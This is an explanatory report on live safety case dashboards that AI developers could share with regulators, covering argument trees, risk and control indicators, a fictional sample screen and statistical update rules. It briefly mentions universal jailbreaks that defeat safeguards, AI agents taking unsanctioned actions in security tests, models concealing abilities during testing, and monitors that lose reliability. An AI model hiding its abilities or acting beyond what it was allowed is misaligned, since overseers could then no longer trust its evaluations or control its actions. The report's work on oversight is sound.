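# Live safety case dashboards shared by AI developers with regulators and the public

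## What is a safety case, and what would make one live?

A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why people should accept that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Under the older approach, firms showed that a product was safe by showing that it followed the design rules. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s weakened confidence in that approach because the rules gave firms little reason to examine their systems as a whole. Regulators in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail now commonly have to approve a safety case before granting a licence.

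Since about 2024, AI developers and government researchers have been trying to write safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A live safety case dashboard would display such a case, update its evidence and status as new data arrived, and let regulators see it and the public see part of it. It is still a proposal, with no publicly known working example.

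### The parts of a safety case

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a full safety case for an imaginary AI assistant with dangerous capabilities and safeguards around them. A shortened version, adapted here to biological weapons, could run as follows.

- C0: With its safeguards on, the assistant adds no more than a set amount to the expected yearly harm from biological weapons.
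  - C1: The assistant could add more than that in only one way, by helping novices to make a pathogen. Evidence: experts' reading of the dangerous-capability tests.
  - C2: While the safeguards stay in place, the help that novices can get keeps the added harm below the limit.
    - C2.1: Getting round the safeguards takes more time than almost any novice would spend. Evidence: the results of a red team, a group of people whom the developer pays to try.
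    - C2.2: The red team is more skilled than a typical novice, and its test requests resemble a novice's. Evidence: hiring records, terms of pay, expert review of the requests.
    - C2.3: If the risk climbs towards the limit, the developer corrects the deployment within one month. Evidence: written policies and red-team tests that continue after release.
  - C3: The safeguards stay in place for as long as the assistant is on offer. Evidence: the developer's commitments, and an assessment that no outsider is likely to be able to remove them.

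Each C is a claim, a statement that must hold for the conclusion to hold. The evidence is what an inspector could examine, such as test logs and contracts. The argument is the reasoning that joins evidence to claims and lower claims to higher ones. It is easy to overlook because the page shows it mostly through indentation. C2.2 is there to support the argument, because a red team that finds no hole proves little if its members were unskilled or had no reason to try hard. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* states more generally that negative evidence needs a positive argument that the search was a good one.

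The context is the setting in which the case holds. Here, people can reach the assistant only through the developer's own service. The assistant is trained to refuse harmful requests, and the service screens inputs and outputs with classifiers, checks users' identities and bans accounts. If the developer published the model's weights (the numerical parameters, which others could run on their own machines), the whole tree would be void. Assumptions are what the developer takes as given. Clymer and colleagues assume, among other things, that a novice needs at least two weeks of effort to cause large-scale harm and that attempts are spread evenly over the year. They concede that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that each can be made to err on the side of caution.

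How does a red-team result turn into a statement about harm? Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model. Let a be the number of attempts a year and D the damage from a successful one. Let f(t) describe how much time t novices are willing to put into an attempt, and p(t) the chance that an attempt of that length succeeds. The expected yearly harm is then

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates R for a world with the safeguarded assistant and for a world without any assistant, and the difference is the uplift. In this calculation, safeguards delay the novice. Suppose, with invented figures, that a novice needs answers to 200 requests and would make ten a day to an unguarded assistant, finishing in 20 days. If the red team's results imply that getting around the safeguards would take another 100 days, the novice has the same chance of success on day 120 that he would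 have had on day 20 without them. Whether he would still be trying on day 120 depends on f(t), which the developer can only get by asking experts. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with very uncertain parameters, but it allows a critic who rejects the conclusion to point to the number he disputes.

Safety engineers often draw such trees in goal structuring notation (GSN), a set of diagram symbols developed at the University of York in the 1990s. In GSN, claims are called goals and items of evidence are called solutions. A strategy symbol shows how a group of lower goals together supports the one above, and other symbols record context and assumptions. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

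### Who writes it, who reviews it and who decides

Buhl, Sett and colleagues describe a three-step process. The developer writes the case because it knows the system best. A reviewer inside or outside the company then looks for flaws in it. Finally, the case goes to a decision-maker, which may be the company's leadership or a regulator. A regulator sometimes does the reviewing as well. The reviewer is supposed to presume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

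In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written for the AI Security Institute, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues place a red team between the writer of the safety case and the decision-maker. The red team attacks the argument, then either returns the case to the writer with comments or passes it to the decision-maker, who can also send it back. Buhl and colleagues expect safety cases to be most useful inside companies for now, and can imagine developers sharing and publishing them later. In one of their examples, which is close to live use, someone posts a new way around the safeguards on social media, and an incident team opens the case from the time of release to judge whether the existing defences are still enough.

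Buhl and colleagues take it as a core lesson from other industries that errors and confirmation bias can badly damage a safety case without a capable reviewer. They suggest that a third party might give the regulator a competing "risk case" for comparison. Feakins and colleagues criticize this idea, pointing out that safety engineers designed risk cases to replace safety cases and that Britain's Ministry of Defence reviewed the method and rejected it.

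System cards and risk reports cover some of the same material as safety cases. A developer publishes a system card with a model to report its test results and safeguards. A risk report is the developer's periodic written assessment of the risks of its models and the adequacy of its safeguards. Either might contain the red-team result under C2.1, but neither has to set out every step and assumption between that result and the conclusion that the model is safe enough. Buhl and colleagues think that system cards arguably already make an implicit safety argument, usually that the model is too weak to do serious harm. A risk report that laid out its reasoning claim by claim, for one system in one setting, would also be a safety case.

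### Why a case goes out of date

The tree above describes one model behind one set of safeguards on the day the developer wrote it. Developers keep training, and each new checkpoint (a saved version of the model) may have abilities that the tests under C1 did not measure. New tools can also give a model untested abilities without further training. Experts who cleared an assistant as a source of advice may need to reassess it once it can search the literature or run laboratory software. C1 could also become false as the science advances. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes AI systems that design proteins and automate parts of biological research, though it calls the evidence on weapons limited and contested.

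New attack methods bear on C2.1. Clymer and colleagues note that far more people probe a model after its release than before. One of them may find and share a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on any request. New uses change the context. For example, if the developer opens the assistant to customers whose identity it does not check, account bans become much less effective.

Even improvements to safeguards make a safety case more out of date. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer retrains its assistant and classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, so after a month the safeguards in use differ somewhat from those the red team first tested. They are presumably better, but someone has to check that they are.

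Buhl and colleagues propose including an expiry condition in the safety case. Their sketch leaves a margin for one year of improvement in prompting and scaffolding (software that helps a model work through a task) and for extra training using roughly a tenth of the original computation. Once the system uses up this margin, the developer must prepare a new case. They also want developers to track measurements tied to particular claims, such as how often the model refuses harmful requests, and to update the case at regular intervals or after events such as a new jailbreak.

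### What safety engineers find missing

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety assurance and law at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Their main complaint is that much of the AI literature starts the case too late, when the developer tests a finished model, finds nothing alarming and argues from there. In aerospace, they write, an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights are one step among many. Feakins and colleagues want the case for an AI system to begin before training and continue until the system is retired.

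They also lack the risk management that a safety case should be based on. Safety engineers start by listing hazards, estimate the likelihood and severity of harm from each, remove or reduce what they can, and record who has accepted the remaining risk. They keep track of this in a hazard log, and a linked tracking system can allocate the outstanding work. Without such a process, a safety case tends towards "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company had already decided. Some AI safety cases lack even an argument. In one published framework on cyber risk, Feakins and colleagues found evidence attached directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no reasoning to connect the two.

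Their GSN example has a branch for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The branch requires controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, including filtering the training data, further training to discourage harmful answers, checking who gets access, and monitoring outputs. The results are placeholders ("X%"), so the example illustrates the structure of a safety case but doesn't show that any actual model is safe.

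Buhl and colleagues do call the safety case a living document and devote a page to its life cycle, a brief treatment that Feakins and colleagues acknowledge. The example by Clymer and colleagues continues its tests after release and sets a deadline for repairs, but its list of safeguards doesn't cover the choice of training data. The York critique seems right on that point, and a dashboard that starts on release day would also miss that choice. More fundamentally, the institute's own researchers, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, say that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system, and even in older industries there is little empirical evidence that safety cases reduce harm, though most practitioners believe that they do.

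### Three meanings of "live"

"Live" can describe a dashboard's data, its argument or the reader's view of them, and any one of these could be live without the others.

Current data means measurements of the system as it runs now. Automatic records make this fairly easy for some evidence, such as the number of requests that a classifier blocks. It is much harder to keep expert judgements current, and several claims in the example by Clymer and colleagues rest on them. For instance, experts have to judge whether the red team is still better than a typical novice, because this can't be measured automatically.

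Re-evaluating the argument means that a person or an agreed rule determines how the new data affect the claims. A company could publish a chart of blocked requests that refreshes every minute and still wrongly mark C2.1 as sound a month after a jailbreak that its classifiers miss, because the chart would not show the requests that got through.

Prompt visibility means that the regulator or the public learns of a change soon after the developer does. A developer with excellent internal monitoring might re-examine its case every morning but tell nobody outside the company until its next scheduled report. Another developer could immediately alert outsiders to the result of a test that it runs only once a year.

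How quickly a safety case needs to be updated depends on the risk. Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit because novices need time to make use of the help, so a one-month period for repairs was short enough. A regulator who received quarterly updates might learn of the jailbreak only after it had been fixed, or when it was too late to act. For threats that an attacker could carry out within days, even one month would be too slow, and Clymer and colleagues leave that problem open.

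### Who could receive a dashboard

Four public bodies are the obvious candidates. The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests frontier models and researches safety cases. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents from frontier developers under a 2025 state law. The US Commerce Department's testing centre, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

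A safety case that keeps changing needs more reviewing than one submitted once, and it is doubtful whether the American centre could currently do that work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research, and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three of its senior officials are to move to the White House.

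## What would a shared dashboard show?

No AI developer is known to have published a design for a live safety case dashboard, though parts of one exist. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version of the company's policy on catastrophic risks, planned a "Scorecard" of the current risk level in each category the company tracked. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers keep a risk register, a constantly updated record of every known risk, for their own staff. Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing, already runs a public platform that tracks models from 15 developers, and gives some of its scores in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. A dashboard built on a safety case would add the argument that connects such scores to claims about safety, so readers could see which claim would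 fail if a score dropped.

### The elements of the display

The top of the screen would show the exact version of the model and the uses the safety case covers. Without the version, a reader can't tell whether the evidence concerns the system now in use. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto on how to write such cases, warns that evidence may fail to justify the claim it is meant to support, because there is too little of it or because engineers checked their test method against an earlier version of the system.

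The argument tree would come next, with a status beside each claim. "Supported" would mean the evidence meets a standard the developer and the regulator agreed on beforehand. "Refuted" would mean the evidence shows the claim is false. "Undetermined" would mean the evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory, or a serious doubt remains unanswered.

A reader who opened a claim would see its indicators. Each reading needs a threshold, a sample size, a range of uncertainty and the time of the last measurement. For example, eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that the UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in cybersecurity tests in July 2026. A dashboard showing only that count would leave out that the actions occurred in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. If the runs were independent, the true share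 of runs with such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 4.5% to 14%, a range wide enough to include many possible thresholds.

A separate list would show open defeaters, which are doubts that have not been answered. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each one, with fields for the reason behind the doubt, the assumption it depends on and the damage it could do to the argument. When a developer dismisses a defeater, the record should keep the reason for dismissing it so that a reviewer can examine the decision later. A similar list would show incidents and link each one to the claims it affects.

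The change log should cover the thresholds and the wording of the claims, as well as the model and its safeguards. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies and found commitments that seemed to have weakened over time without clear justification. They note that when a company publishes no change log, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has sensibly revised a commitment or backed away from it.

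The dashboard would also have to show who is responsible for each claim. Under the current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A regulator with an urgent question needs to know which of these groups can restrict a model immediately. The policies that Stelling and colleagues read often don't make clear who has the final say.

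Finally, each piece of evidence would have an expiry date. Campos and colleagues want developers to repeat capability tests at fixed intervals and after a set increase in the computing power used for training. *Who judges the judges?* (2026), which proposes measuring legal compliance continuously in systems in use, points out that a compliant model may start to break the rules without being changed if users make unforeseen requests. How long a result stays valid is mostly guesswork at present, and Buhl and colleagues list the timing of updates after release among the questions that still need research.

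### Risk indicators and control indicators

Campos and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI divide indicators into two groups. Key risk indicators are measurable proxies for the level of danger, such as a model's score on tests of dangerous skills. They can also come from outside the company, for example from evidence that criminals are using language models more. Key control indicators are proxies, also measurable, for how well the protections work.

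Each risk indicator threshold is paired with a control indicator threshold. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach the corresponding one, or development has to stop until it does. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer whose model solves 60% of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, must protect the model to "security level 3" to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. That limit is the risk tolerance, the amount of risk that the developer (or, better, a regulator) has decided to accept.

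Once any two of the three quantities are fixed, the third follows. As a much simplified example with invented numbers, let R be the yearly risk from the unprotected model, T the tolerance and k the share of the risk that the controls remove. The risk that remains is R(1 − k), so the developer needs

k ≥ 1 − T/R

If the unprotected model carries ten times the tolerated risk, the controls must remove at least 90% of it. If a new version carries twenty times the tolerated risk, they must remove at least 95%, so controls that still remove 90% are no longer enough. A dashboard should therefore show the unprotected model's risk alongside the share of it that the controls remove.

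Few developers could fill in such a display today. Campos and colleagues admit that it is still hard to link a test score numerically to a real-world risk. Stelling and colleagues, whose criteria build on theirs, found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. They also found that thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable", so a dashboard could not show how close a system is to crossing them.

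### What each kind of indicator can miss

Capability results measure what a model could do without safeguards, often by comparing it with another model. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes checking whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than one already assessed. Any mistake in the older assessment then carries over to the new one. Testers also miss abilities they didn't think to look for. Campos and colleagues mention models that accept very long inputs. An assessor who considered only what such a model had learned in training would overlook the help it could give after reading the user's documents. Stelling and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model might conceal an ability during testing.

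The obvious measure of safeguards is the share of prohibited test requests they block, but it misses any trick absent from the test set. Clymer and colleagues instead measure the effort needed to get harmful help from the model. Each member of their imagined red team works through a set of harmful requests, and graders mark every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). The result is a curve of how much help each person obtained against the time it took. The developer bans no accounts during this test, but adds the delay that a ban would have caused. A separate team works out that delay by trying to get past the identity checks. The curve is much more informative about a determined novice than a blocking rate is, but it takes longer to produce and depends on the skill of the people hired. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards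 of frontier AI systems* come with a template for developers to fill in, which could supply some of the dashboard's fields.

Security is harder to put in numbers. Campos and colleagues suggest levels based on how hard it would be for various attackers to steal the model, and they would accept a level as valid only if outsiders had audited it. Between audits, a dashboard that shows no thefts could mean that none happened or that the company missed one.

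A model can behave differently in use than in tests. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides post-release information into data on the model's integration and use, the use of particular applications, and impacts and incidents. A developer's own logs will often contain little of the last two, because other companies run many of the products. Automatic monitors can raise an alarm when signs of risk pass a threshold, but, according to *CENTRY* (2026), they don't identify the source of the risk. Someone still has to work out which claim in the safety case is affected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that a monitor can become unreliable if developers optimise a system using the monitor's scores. The model's written reasoning, which some monitors read, may then be a poorer guide to what the model is doing.

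Incident counts depend on what a company calls an incident and how hard it looks for them, so a rise may reflect better detection. They also come late. An incident could show that C2.1, the claim about how long it takes to get round the safeguards against biological misuse, was false, but only after the misuse had occurred. Records of near misses would be more useful, if the company defines a near miss the same way every month.

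Response times show whether the organisation can keep its promises, and OpenAI has published figures that a dashboard could use with little change. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own training and testing. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces the activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

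Even when staff meet both limits, an hour could pass between detection and pause. Neither limit counts the time before detection, which may matter more. Because the limits are targets, a dashboard would also need to show the times the company actually achieved. It would need to show the slowest cases separately, since a good average could hide an alert that sat unread for a day.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers, meaning the computation used to run the monitored models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company didn't say what share of its total computation it monitors. The monitoring would add 2% to OpenAI's total inference compute if it covered a tenth of it, and 20% if it covered all of it. A regulator would want to see both the overhead and the share monitored, since a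 company could quietly halve its coverage and still report an overhead of 20%.

### A sample screen

The screen below is an illustration for the biological-misuse case. No such developer or model exists, and the dates and readings are fictional.

**Illustration: Assistant 4.2, checkpoint 17, at 09:00 on 7 October**

Scope: text answers through the developer's own service, for customers who have passed an identity check. The case does not cover laboratory software.

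C0 (the assistant's added harm stays below the limit): **undetermined since 5 October**

| Claim | Status | Latest reading | Threshold | Sample and uncertainty | Last measured | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1. Helping novices is the only route to serious added harm | Supported | 9 of 10 experts agree, having read the capability tests | At least 8 of 10 | 10 experts, 4 sets of tests | 2 September | 2 December or next checkpoint |
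| C2. Added harm stays below the limit while the safeguards hold | Undetermined | Highest expert forecast for one month ahead: 90% of the limit | Below 100% | 15 experts; lowest forecast 5% | 1 October | 1 November |
| C2.1. Getting round the safeguards takes too long for almost any novice | Undetermined (open defeater) | 1,992 of 2,000 prohibited test requests blocked (99.6%) | At least 99% | 95% interval: 99.2% to 99.8% | 7 October, 02:40 | 14 October |
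| C2.1, second indicator | | Extra time to get 200 requests answered: 100 days | At least 60 days | 12 red-team members; 90% interval: 70 to 150 days | 20 September | 20 December |
| C2.2. The red team is more skilled than a novice and its requests are realistic | Supported | Outside experts call 190 of 200 requests typical of a novice (95%); all hiring records checked | At least 90%; all records | 95% interval for requests: 91% to 97% | 20 September | 20 December |
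| C2.3. The developer corrects the deployment within one month | Supported | Slowest repair in the past year: 11 days | At most 30 days | 6 repairs and 2 drills; too few for an interval | 28 September | 28 December |
| C3. The safeguards stay in place | Undetermined (no data) | Share of requests that pass through the classifiers: no reading | 100% | Log feed failed | 6 October, 14:10 | Expired 7 October, 02:10 |

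- Open defeater, against C2.1: on 5 October someone posted a jailbreak that works on another company's assistant. Nobody has tried it on the current classifiers. It threatens the assumption that the test requests include the tricks now in circulation. Severity: high. Answer due: 9 October.
- Incidents in the past 90 days: one. A customer used a bought account that had passed the identity check, and the developer closed it after six hours. Affects C2.1.
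- Changes: the developer retrained the classifiers at 02:00 on 7 October. It has not changed the model since 2 September, or any threshold since release.
- Accountable owner: the head of safeguards, who can restrict the service without further approval.

Every reading on this screen meets its threshold, but the top claim is still undetermined. The screen follows *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) in treating a claim with an unresolved defeater, and every claim above it, as unsupported for now. Readers who saw the same numbers without the argument would see no reason for concern.

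Other entries depend heavily on judgement. The forecasts for C2 range from 5% to 90% of the limit, and the developer cautiously uses the highest. C2.3 draws on only six repairs and two drills. Clymer and colleagues recommend drills, in which staff rehearse a repair before they need one, but a drill that everyone expects is not a demanding test.

### Why "no data" must look different from "safe"

The reading for C3 is missing because a log feed failed. A carelessly designed dashboard would show the claim as green because no requests were known to have bypassed the classifiers. The same mistake is possible when monitoring works but covers only part of the activity. Until OpenAI widened its monitoring in the summer of 2026, it focused on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run and model use that involved tools. A count of alerts from that time would miss any problems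 in the unmonitored runs.

Zero successful attacks in a small sample is weak evidence of safety. If a red team makes n independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That upper limit is about one in ten after 30 failed attempts and one in a thousand after 3,000. A dashboard that left out sample sizes would show both results as "0 successful attacks".

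The dashboard should give missing data its own mark and state whether the developer never took the measurement, the feed failed, or the evidence expired. Fields that the developer withholds from the public need a different mark, or readers will mistake secrecy for an outage. However, if the top claim lost its support every time a feed failed for a minute, officials would soon stop paying attention. Clymer and colleagues raise a similar worry about evaluations so cautious that they end up "crying wolf". Giving each reading an expiry time is a reasonable compromise. In the sample, C3 kept its status for twelve hours after the feed failed and then lost it automatically.

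### The dispute over a single score

Reducing all this to one number, or to a red, amber or green light, would not show which parts of the safety case are unfinished. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, already publishes a similar figure, an "Autonomy Readiness Measure" of how complete all the claims in its safety case are, weighted across the claims. Aurora's *4Q24 Shareholder Letter* put it at 99% at the end of January 2025 for the route from Dallas to Houston, up from 97% three months earlier. Aurora attributed the rise to software claims it had closed. An investor could see that the work was nearly done, but not whether the remaining 1% concerned paperwork or the brakes.

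A more serious problem is that an average lets strong claims make up for weak ones, when a safety case is no stronger than its weakest necessary claim. The sample tree has five claims at its lowest level. Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in four of them and 50% confident in the fifth. The average is 86%, but if the claims are independent and all five must hold, the chance that they do is 0.95⁴ × 0.5, or about 41%. Weighting the claims doesn't solve the problem, because somebody has to choose the weights and the average doesn't show what they chose. *Defeater Cards* also warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour.

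Combined letter grades have the same weakness. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a panel of reviewers grades AI companies. No company gets more than a C- for existential safety, which covers threats to humanity's survival. One company earns a B+ in another part of the index, so its overall grade might look respectable to a reader who hasn't seen the separate grades.

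Officials can fairly reply that a duty officer who receives an alert at night can't read a whole argument tree before deciding whether to telephone the company. Campos and colleagues also see value in a single number. In their framework, a control threshold summarises the combined effect of several protections, so a developer can decide how much protection it needs before choosing how to provide it. They cite aviation, where the US regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

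These are good arguments for a number attached to one kind of harm. A flight-hour limit has a plain meaning, and engineers can trace a breach back to the part that failed. An overall score for a company or a model has no such meaning because it adds together things like classifier strength and repair speed. Neither example does much to support such a score. Aurora also didn't use its percentage as a pass mark. It said it would not launch driverless operations until the whole safety case was closed.

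Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* instead proposes that developers disclose all significant evidence bearing on current and near-future risk, even if their reports make no specific claim about how large the risk is. An expert with a week to study such a report could use it, but it would give the duty officer no basis for a decision.

The officer needs the status of the top claim, the reason for it, the next deadline and a person to call. For the sample screen, the summary could read: "Undetermined since 5 October. One possible jailbreak is untested and one log feed is down. Answer due from the head of safeguards by 9 October." This takes a few seconds longer to read than a traffic light, but the officer can then ask for the test result, or ask the developer to restrict biology questions until it arrives.

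## How would new data change the safety argument?

On the sample screen, the claim that the safeguards stay in place lost its status after twelve hours without data, under a rule the developer had written beforehand. A live safety case needs such rules for every kind of new evidence. They have to specify which claim a reading bears on, which readings would leave that claim unsupported, and what then happens to the claims that depend on it. Safety engineers have worked on rules like these for more than a decade, mostly for aircraft and self-driving cars.

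### Dynamic safety cases and UL 4600

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) is a four-page paper that proposes updating safety cases while a system is in service, and illustrates the idea with an aviation example. Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai work at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Ibrahim Habli is one of the York researchers who now criticise how AI developers use safety cases.

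In slides based on the paper *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, Habli divides the work into four activities. Engineers identify the doubts in an argument, monitor quantities that bear on them, analyse whether the readings still support the claims, and respond. He gives two example rules for the response. If traffic density rises above the level that the argument assumed, software automatically removes the branches that depend on that assumption. If confidence in a claim falls below a set level, software creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect the evidence. Habli leaves open how much automation a dynamic safety case needs.

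UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, requires developers to connect operating data to the safety case. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain how developers do this with safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a metric with a threshold, and is attached to a particular claim. If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim is false, but a claim can also be false when all its indicators are within their thresholds. The standard doesn't let developers rely only on lagging indicators, which count events such as crashes after they happen. They also need leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, which can give warning of an accident.

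A threshold also needs an exposure, which is the term Denney and Pai (2024) use in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* for the period or number of events over which failures are counted. For example, "at most two failures" means little without "in ten taxi operations".

Software for all this exists. Denney and Pai's prototype, in a NASA tool called AdvoCATE, links indicators to claims in a table and turns them green or red as data arrive. It also has a dashboard with charts and a list of hazards ordered by risk. *Build, monitor, and measure your live safety case in nLoop* (Cârlan, 2023) presents a commercial product for makers of autonomous vehicles. However, *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, about robots that work alongside people, describes practical applications of such systems as scarce.

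### From a reading to a review

The table combines these methods into a proposed process for updating an AI safety case. It separates the work that software could do from the decisions that a person must make, some of them long before the reading is taken.

| Step | What software can do | What people have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A measurement arrives | Record the time, the sample and the version of the model | Which requests belong in the test, and what counts as a miss |
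| 2. The system compares it with the threshold | Calculate the range of uncertainty and compare it | The threshold and the level of confidence, in advance |
| 3. The claim's status changes | Apply the agreed rule | The status of claims that depend on expert opinion |
| 4. The change passes up the tree | Find and mark every claim that depends on this one | Whether the tree still describes the system |
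| 5. Someone reviews the change | Alert the owner of the claim and start the clock | The cause, whether to restore support, and whether to restrict the system |

Sometimes an event starts the process by making old measurements doubtful. An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), lists model updates, jumps in capability, changes in deployment and new intelligence about threats. The reviewers want every case to include such triggers and the conditions under which it stops being valid. They argue that even a well-built case "degrades silently" without them.

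UL 4600 requires developers to tie each reading in step 1 to the version of the system it came from. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) likewise calls for timestamps and automatic links to earlier versions, so that a reviewer can compare the new system with the old one.

For step 4, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) use traffic-light colours in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*. Where a claim needs all its sub-claims, it is green only if they are all green. If some are orange and none is red, the parent is orange. Under their strict rule, a single red sub-claim makes the parent red, while under their permissive rule it does so only if none of the other sub-claims is green. Taken literally, the permissive rule gives no colour to a parent with one red and one green sub-claim. Orange would be the natural choice, but a regulator would want that in writing before the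 situation arose.

The strict rule is the safer of the two, but it blurs the distinction between a refuted claim and an unsupported one. If someone shows that the red team was less skilled than a typical novice, claim C2.2 is refuted, but the assistant may still be within the permitted amount of added harm. The developer has only lost its reason for believing so, which leaves the top claim undetermined. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Steve Barrett and colleagues, a doubt can likewise show that one claim is false, while the claims above it become unsupported. The two situations may be equally urgent, but a dashboard that called the top claim "refuted" would be reporting a finding that nobody had made.

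Step 5 can end with a new status for the same argument or with a new argument. Denney, Menzies and Pai think that arguments should not need frequent updates, and that an argument that has to change after the system enters service was invalid to begin with. On that view, the status might change every day, but a rewritten argument should lead people to ask what those who approved the original missed. AI developers will probably have to rewrite their arguments more often than aircraft makers do, because they change their products more often.

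When reviewers face several doubts at once, they need to decide which to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues suggest starting with those that are likely to be right, easy to investigate, or high enough in the argument tree to make work further down pointless. These criteria can conflict, so reviewers have to use judgement in setting the order.

In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) let software both raise and lower confidence in a safety claim, but not equally fast. In their simulation of a driving function that has to recognise construction cones, confidence grows while no indicator breaches its threshold and drops promptly when one does. They accept that this departs from the exact rules of probability because they care more about a quick reaction. For a case shared with a regulator, it would be sensible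 to go further and let software withdraw support by itself but require a named person to restore it, because wrongly restoring support might leave a dangerous system running with a green mark beside it, while wrongly withdrawing it only wastes some of the reviewers' time.

### A worked example

Take a simpler claim than those in the tree: a safeguard blocks at least 95% of prohibited test requests. The developer sends 200 such requests and 4 get through. The observed miss rate is 2%, comfortably below the permitted 5%, but a different 200 requests might have given a different count. The cautious question is how high the true miss rate could be. For x misses in n tests, the one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate u at which so few misses would occur only one time in twenty:

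P(at most x misses in n tests, if the true rate is u) = 0.05

With 4 misses in 200, u is about 4.5%. Since that is below 5%, the claim is supported.

Then the developer updates the model. The 200 results describe the old version, so the developer runs a quick test of 50 requests on the new one, and 3 get through. The upper bound is now close to 15%, so the results no longer support the claim, but they don't refute it either. The corresponding lower bound is about 1.7%, so the new version could be as good as the old one or several times worse. The test would have needed 6 misses to show, at the same level of confidence, that the true rate was above 5%. The claim should therefore be marked undetermined. UL 4600's rule that a breached indicator makes its claim false would be too harsh here, unless the indicator were defined to account for this uncertainty.

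Every claim further up the tree that depends on this one becomes undetermined too. Software could do all of this within seconds of the last test. A reviewer then reads the three answers that got through. They might share a cause, such as a language that the updated classifier handles badly, or they might be borderline answers that the grader marked too severely.

If the developer repairs a fault in the safeguard, the repaired safeguard is a new system, so testing starts again from zero. The developer then needs 59 tests in which nothing gets through to restore support, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05 and 0.95⁵⁸ is just over it.

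If the developer changes nothing and tests again, the three misses still count, so it needs 103 more tests without a miss, for a total of 153. If it discarded the batch with the misses and ran 59 new tests, it would be choosing its evidence. A safeguard with a true miss rate of exactly 5% has nearly a 5% chance of passing 59 tests without a miss, and a 22% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts. The change log therefore has to include every batch, even abandoned ones.

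The 59-test route also often fails good safeguards. A safeguard that misses 2% of requests would get through 59 tests without a miss only about 30% of the time, but would pass a 200-test version that allows up to 4 misses about 63% of the time. A developer who wants its claim to hold up under routine testing should use larger samples or build a safeguard that performs well above the threshold.

It is tempting to avoid the retest by adding the new results to the old. Together they show 7 misses in 250, or 2.8%, which looks much better than 3 in 50. This assumes that the update changed nothing, which is exactly what the test was supposed to find out. (Even then, the upper bound would be slightly above 5%.)

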